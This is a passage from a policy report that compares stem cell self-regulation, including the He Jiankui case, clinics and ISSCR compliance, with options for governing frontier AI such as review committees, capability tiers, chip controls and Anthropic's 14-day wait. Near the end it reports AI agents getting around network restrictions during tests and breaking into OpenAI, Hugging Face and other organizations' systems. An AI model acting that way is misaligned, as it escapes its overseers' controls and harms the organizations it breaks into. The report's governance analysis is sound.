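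David Baltimore, who helped organize Asilomar and chaired the committee behind the Hong Kong summit, called the He Jiankui case a "failure of self-regulation" by the scientific community. The serious punishment came from the state, when a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison and jailed two of his associates. *Points to consider in the development of national human genome editing policy* quotes the reported grounds, that they had knowingly violated the country's regulations and ethical principles. He Jiankui has since been released.

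The guidelines were still of some use. Because scientists had already agreed that nobody should start a pregnancy with edited embryos, He Jiankui could not plausibly claim to be working within accepted practice, and condemnation came quickly from China and abroad. But the statements of 2015 and 2016 did not deter the one scientist known to have been determined to ignore them, and there is little reason to think stronger wording would have.

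Scientists disagreed about what to do next. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* reports that the organizers of the Hong Kong summit judged the risks too great for clinical trials but suggested it was time to define a responsible path towards them. A group that included Eric Lander, Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier called in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable editing. Several leading Chinese ethicists proposed stronger regulation and registration in China. According to *Making sense of it all*, the reforms that followed have arguably not changed the conditions or the culture that encouraged He.

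### Clinics that need neither grants nor journals

He Jiankui was a university scientist who wanted the respect of his peers. Many people who sell stem cell treatments do not need that respect, because their income comes directly from patients. ISSCR's *Clinical Translation of Stem Cell-based Interventions* (2025) tells clinicians to prove that cells are safe and effective before marketing them if the cells have been substantially altered or will do a different job from the one they did in the body.

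One such treatment injects cells from a patient's fat into the eye to treat macular degeneration, a disease that destroys central vision. Fat cells do not normally support the retina, and the ISSCR cites well-documented reports of patients who lost vision after the injections.

The market for unproven stem cell treatments grew while the ISSCR guidelines were in force. The bioethicist Leigh Turner and the biologist Paul Knoepfler counted 351 American businesses selling them in 2016, with 570 clinics. By 2021 Turner's count had reached 1,480 businesses and 2,754 clinics. Some of the increase may reflect better searching, but these counts give no evidence that the ISSCR was restraining the industry.

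Clinics often argue that the rules for drugs don't apply to them because they barely alter the cells. In 2019 a federal judge in Florida rejected this argument in a case the FDA brought against a company whose clinic had treated patients who later lost their sight. A judge in California ruled against the FDA in a similar case in 2022, and an appeals court did not reverse that decision until 2024. Unlike the ISSCR, the FDA can obtain a court order to stop a treatment, but suing thousands of clinics one at a time is slow.

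The clinics show that self-regulation can influence people who need a university, a grant or a good reputation among scientists, but has little influence over businesses that can make money without them. Many clinic owners never belonged to the profession that wrote the rules, so it would be unfair to count every clinic as a breach of self-regulation.

### How well do other scientists comply?

There is little evidence about compliance in ordinary laboratories. A good study would compare what committees approved with what scientists then did, or compare similar laboratories in places with and without a legal requirement. The interviews and the 2007 survey do neither. Statements in published papers are more common, but scientists write these themselves, and those who skipped review have a strong reason not to say so.

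The best measurements of compliance concern a different set of ISSCR rules, the 2023 standards for reporting the quality and identity of stem cells. From October 2023, the society's journal, *Stem Cell Reports*, required authors to complete a checklist based on these standards. In *Improving rigor and reproducibility through implementation of the ISSCR standards*, Fischer, Mosher and colleagues (2026) examined a small, anonymized sample and found consistent gaps in the reporting of critical data about cells and methods.

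Rossant (2026), the journal's editor-in-chief, acknowledged in *Enhancing rigor and reproducibility* that editors had only scanned the checklists and had not sent them to reviewers. Since April 2026, reviewers have received them and commented on whether the details are sufficient. An incomplete form about cell quality matters much less than an unapproved embryo experiment, and scientists may take the ethical rules more seriously. Even so, authors were leaving out required information in the ISSCR's own journal, and for more than two years the journal did little to check compliance.

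Compliance is also hard to judge where the rules are unclear. If committees classify similar embryo models differently, as Lewis and Holm fear, two laboratories could both comply even though only one went through full review.

Few serious breaches by stem cell researchers have become public apart from He's. That is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the guidelines caused the good conduct. British scientists also have to obey a criminal law. Many prohibited experiments are too difficult to attempt or would bring a scientist little benefit, and most researchers probably would not want to clone a child even if no guidelines forbade it. The Saudi group's 10-day limit is better evidence of influence, because its members cited a rule that did not bind them. A few such cases can show that some scientists take the norms seriously, but not how many would still follow them if it meant giving up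 a valuable experiment.

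## Which parts of the system have counterparts in AI research, and where does the comparison break?

Writers who look to biology for lessons about AI mostly discuss Asilomar and genome editing, and they disagree about how much scientists' own rules can achieve. The most favorable view is in a chapter by David Baltimore and Robin Lovell-Badge in *Realizing the Promise and Minimizing the Perils of AI for Science* (Jamieson, Kearney and Mazza, 2025). Baltimore worked on the Asilomar rules, Lovell-Badge worked on the ISSCR rules, and both led international summits on genome editing. They know of no attempt to make gene-edited babies since He Jiankui's, but they are reluctant to credit the summits' statements for that. They think leading scientists should propose guiding principles for AI now, and they accept that stricter governance may be necessary. Their advice is mainly about using AI in scientific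 research, a narrower subject than building frontier models.

The historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser expect less from principles. Their article in Issues in Science and Technology, *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, argues that self-policing by technical experts is never enough, that people outside the research community must take part in oversight, and that reviews must recur. One of their examples is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the mayor held a hearing on recombinant DNA the same evening in June 1976 that NIH announced its guidelines. A local board met twice a week that autumn. Residents asked for a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, which went beyond the federal rules, and the city passed an ordinance in February 1977. Cambridge then became a center of the biotechnology industry. The ordinance clearly did not prevent that growth, though it may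 not deserve much credit for it, since Harvard and MIT were already there.

Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, object to Asilomar as a model. They argue that the 2017 AI meeting there, an invitation-only event that produced 23 voluntary principles, restricted public involvement and helped industry control the governance of AI. They also describe a meeting held 25 years after the original conference, where the participants, including many of the original organizers, agreed that the Asilomar model no longer suited biotechnology, partly because commercial interests had created conflicts of interest. That concern applies at least as strongly to AI. The charge of favoring industry fits the 2017 meeting's organizer, the Future of Life Institute, less well, because in March 2023 it asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. The leading companies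 did not do so.

None of these writers works out a comparison with the ISSCR guidelines, and nobody else seems to have published a detailed one, so the parallels below are this report's own suggestions.

### A committee with a grant to withhold

Researchers at Stanford University built what is probably the closest AI counterpart to a stem cell oversight committee. American universities already had review boards to protect people who take part in experiments, but under federal rules those boards are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) notes that the boards focus on direct effects on participants. They usually don't review projects that involve only algorithms.

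*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes how Stanford's Ethics and Society Review tried to fill the gap. Applicants to a major AI grant program at the university had to add a short statement of their project's risks to society and how they would reduce them. After the program chose the proposals it wanted to fund, a panel of faculty from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and anthropology reviewed the statements. The panel could raise risks that the applicants had missed or suggest collaborators. The program released the money only once the review was complete.

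The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It went back to the applicants at least once on all the large projects and on 29% of the small ones. In a survey, 58% of researchers felt the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. These results are encouraging, but researchers who hope for another grant have a reason to be polite, and a changed design is not necessarily safer. The panel also had less power than a stem cell committee. It could recommend against funding, but the grant program made the final decision, and a researcher with other money could go ahead anyway.

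Bernstein and colleagues chose the grant stage because they thought checks at publication, such as those at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, came too late, after researchers had settled on their data and methods. In 2020 NeurIPS began asking authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, and a year later it moved to a checklist. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to questions on topics including a paper's limitations, its possible harms and any ethics approval for work with human participants. The organizers can reject a paper that omits the checklist, but authors may answer "no" if they give a reason. Reviewers take the answers into account and can refer a paper for a separate ethics review.

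The checklist resembles the statements that journals require from stem cell scientists, but those scientists report a committee's earlier decision. Most AI researchers have no such decision to report, so the conference has to rely on their own account of the risks.

### Sorting AI projects into tiers

AI companies already use something like tiers in their safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie stronger safeguards to specified levels of AI capability. For example, a company might test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and add protections if the model's capability reaches a specified level. Anthropic published the first safety framework in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed.

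The ISSCR classifies an experiment before it begins, whereas a company can fully apply these tests only after it has at least partly trained the model. The company also writes the levels and decides whether its own model has reached them. A university reviewing its own stem cell scientists has a conflict of interest too, but it applies categories that an outside society wrote.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose much more explicit tiers. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and want to prevent anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it is safe to do so. Their draft treaty sorts training runs by the number of computing operations:

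- Below 10²² operations, developers could train freely.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would need approval and monitoring.
- Above 10²⁴, training would be illegal.

Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach the lower limit in about a week and the upper limit in two years. The ban would have covered some models already public in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

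The draft treaty also covers research that could lead to superintelligence or make cheating on its terms easier. An international body would class such research as either controlled, meaning that governments monitor and report it, or prohibited, and could move the boundary later. This distinction is close to the ISSCR's between Categories 2 and 3A. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. Scher and colleagues cite Asilomar as evidence that scientists may accept prohibitions voluntarily, but under their proposal a coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the treaty with inspections, sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt a forbidden project. They acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist.

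The ISSCR's five categories might look like this in AI. The sorting is only an illustration, and no organization has adopted it:

| Category | AI project | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Measuring how well a public model translates medical leaflets | Ordinary research with an existing model |
| 1B | Training a small model to deceive, in order to study how to detect deception | Low risk at this size, but an oversight body should know about it |
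| 2 | Training a general-purpose model more capable than any before it | Possible large benefits and serious, uncertain risks |
| 3A | Letting a model design and train its successor without human understanding | Nobody can yet show that this is safe |
| 3B | Building a model to help people make biological weapons | No acceptable purpose |

The third row is the most contentious. Scher and colleagues would ban that project, while the companies treat it as their normal business. Unlike opponents in the embryo debate, people who disagree about frontier AI often disagree about facts, especially how likely a disaster is. In that respect, AI is closer to the recombinant DNA research discussed at Asilomar. Better evidence could in principle narrow the dispute, but some of it might not be available until a disaster happens.

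Classification is also hard because developers may discover what a model can do only after training it. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how large a training run has to be to produce dangerous capabilities. They also cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer who stayed just under a fixed limit could build a model that would have taken nine times as much computing two years earlier. The ISSCR had a similar problem with its 2021 test for embryo models.

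The ISSCR's solution for embryo models might carry over to AI. A committee could approve training up to a certain point, then require tests and a report before deciding whether the developer may continue. This would work only if the tests reliably revealed dangerous abilities. Developers can also add abilities after training by giving a model new tools, so the committee would need to be told about major changes at that stage too.

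### What could replace journals and funders?

Like stem cell clinics, frontier AI companies get their money from customers and investors, so they don't need grants or journals. But the people who supply the other things they need could in principle insist on review.

Chips offer the most leverage. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes a machine essential to producing them. Any of the three could act like a strict funder and refuse to supply companies that skip review. But they have little commercial reason to turn away their best customers, and China is developing its own suppliers. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to control the chips.

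Insurers could refuse to cover a company whose plans had not been independently reviewed. Their influence depends on liability, because companies buy insurance against losses they expect to have to pay for. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as opposing any weakening of liability while doubting that liability alone can ensure safety. That seems right, since the worst accidents could cost more than any company or insurer could pay.

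Investors mostly push the other way at present. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that capital markets reward speed more than they penalize risk. It cites an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A long pause would be very expensive for a company with commitments on that scale.

Pressure from customers has a precedent in biology, where large drug companies pushed the makers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders and buyers. Hospitals, banks and governments could similarly refuse to buy AI models without evidence of independent review. But they would usually be judging a finished model, so their refusal, like a journal's refusal to publish a paper, would come after the research was done.

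### Who would write the rules?

AI has no equivalent of the ISSCR. Several academic societies and conferences represent researchers, and the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, represents companies.

Researchers could create a new society fairly quickly, as the ISSCR published its first guidelines only three years after its first annual meeting. The size would also be manageable. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, not far above the ISSCR's membership in 2021. Independence would be harder to achieve, because many members would work for a handful of rival companies and the society would have to judge those companies' most valuable projects.

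Past cases give some idea of when self-governance is likely to emerge. The most successful are probably Asilomar and the campaign that the physicist Leo Szilard began in 1939 to keep research on nuclear fission from helping Germany. Five conditions seem to help:

- People can see the danger clearly.
- The government looks ready to step in.
- The field is small.
- Gatekeepers such as journals cooperate.
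- Respected scientists support the effort.

AI in late 2026 meets most of these conditions, and the main one it lacks is cooperative gatekeepers. The heads of the largest laboratories have publicly called for or endorsed a slower pace, prominent researchers have warned of extinction, and Amodei has outlined possible legislation. The field is very large, but Scher and colleagues think that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development.

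These conditions come from a handful of cases, many of them in biology, and they help explain why an effort starts more than whether it succeeds. Szilard's campaign, for example, partly backfired. Aidinoff and Kaiser recount that Soviet physicists noticed a leading American journal was publishing fewer papers on fission, took this as confirmation that nuclear weapons were potentially feasible, and pressed Moscow harder to take the possibility seriously.

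### Competition and the 14-day wait

Stem cell scientists compete for discoveries, but a laboratory that waits for approval usually loses only a little time, and many of its rivals face similar committees. An AI company has much more to lose by waiting. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that each company can slow its own work but not that of others, so a company that pauses alone may lose its position without making the world safer. Amodei (2026) also warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom.

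Amodei (2026) answers that companies can compete on safety as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. There is some evidence for this influence. When Amodei committed Anthropic in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. But neither company had to slow down to keep that promise. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, and so encourages others to race on capabilities too.

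In November 2026 Anthropic adopted a rule requiring it to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better ones. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called the rule an experiment. He wants legislation to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, but has not imposed that on his own company. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to the pressure to satisfy investors and keep pace with rivals, and adds that Anthropic may lengthen it.

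Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day rule hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that even over six generations of models it would add only 84 days of delay, and argues that a company on course to destroy the world should delay regardless of what its competitors do. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, is less critical. The model built by his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, suggests that a 14-day wait, if kept up throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A 60-to-90-day wait would delay it by about two months. He considers the shorter wait useful practice but wants a much longer one.

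The match with the 14-day limit on embryos appears to be a coincidence, but both rules set a simple number that an observer can check. Anthropic's wait imposes a burden from the first day, which the embryo limit did not do in its early decades. However, the wait only postpones an experiment, whereas the embryo limit ended it, and the wait expires without a reviewer having to agree that it is safe to go on. Outside evaluators might notice if Anthropic broke the rule, but they could not make it comply.

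### Copying, speed and harm inside the laboratory

He Jiankui needed embryos, doctors and willing parents to create gene-edited babies, whereas anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers set during training, can copy them at almost no cost. No committee can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Checking where models came from, as stem cell committees do with cell lines, might persuade universities and careful companies to avoid stolen or unreviewed models, but it would not stop anyone else. The best time for review is therefore before training, while the developer still depends on scarce chips. Even that control could weaken if better methods reduce the computing needed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computing required by a factor of about seven.

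AI also changes faster than committees usually work. The ISSCR needed about two years to replace a failing test for embryo models, and an AI company can release several generations of models in that time. Slow revision of the categories is worse than slow review of a single project, because dangerous projects can go ahead under rules that no longer describe them. If work cannot start without approval, as in Category 2, slow review delays the developer but does not expose the public to the risk.

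Harm can also begin before a company releases anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI between May and July 2026. During internal training and cybersecurity tests, AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers saw some of the unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

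A check at release or publication would have come too late to prevent this, which favors the ISSCR's approach of reviewing projects in advance. But a committee might easily have put these tests in a low category, since they were meant to evaluate models, not release them. The committee would also have needed someone to watch the agents as they worked. Periodic reports suit an embryo model that grows slowly, but they are of little use when an agent can break into another company's computers between reports.
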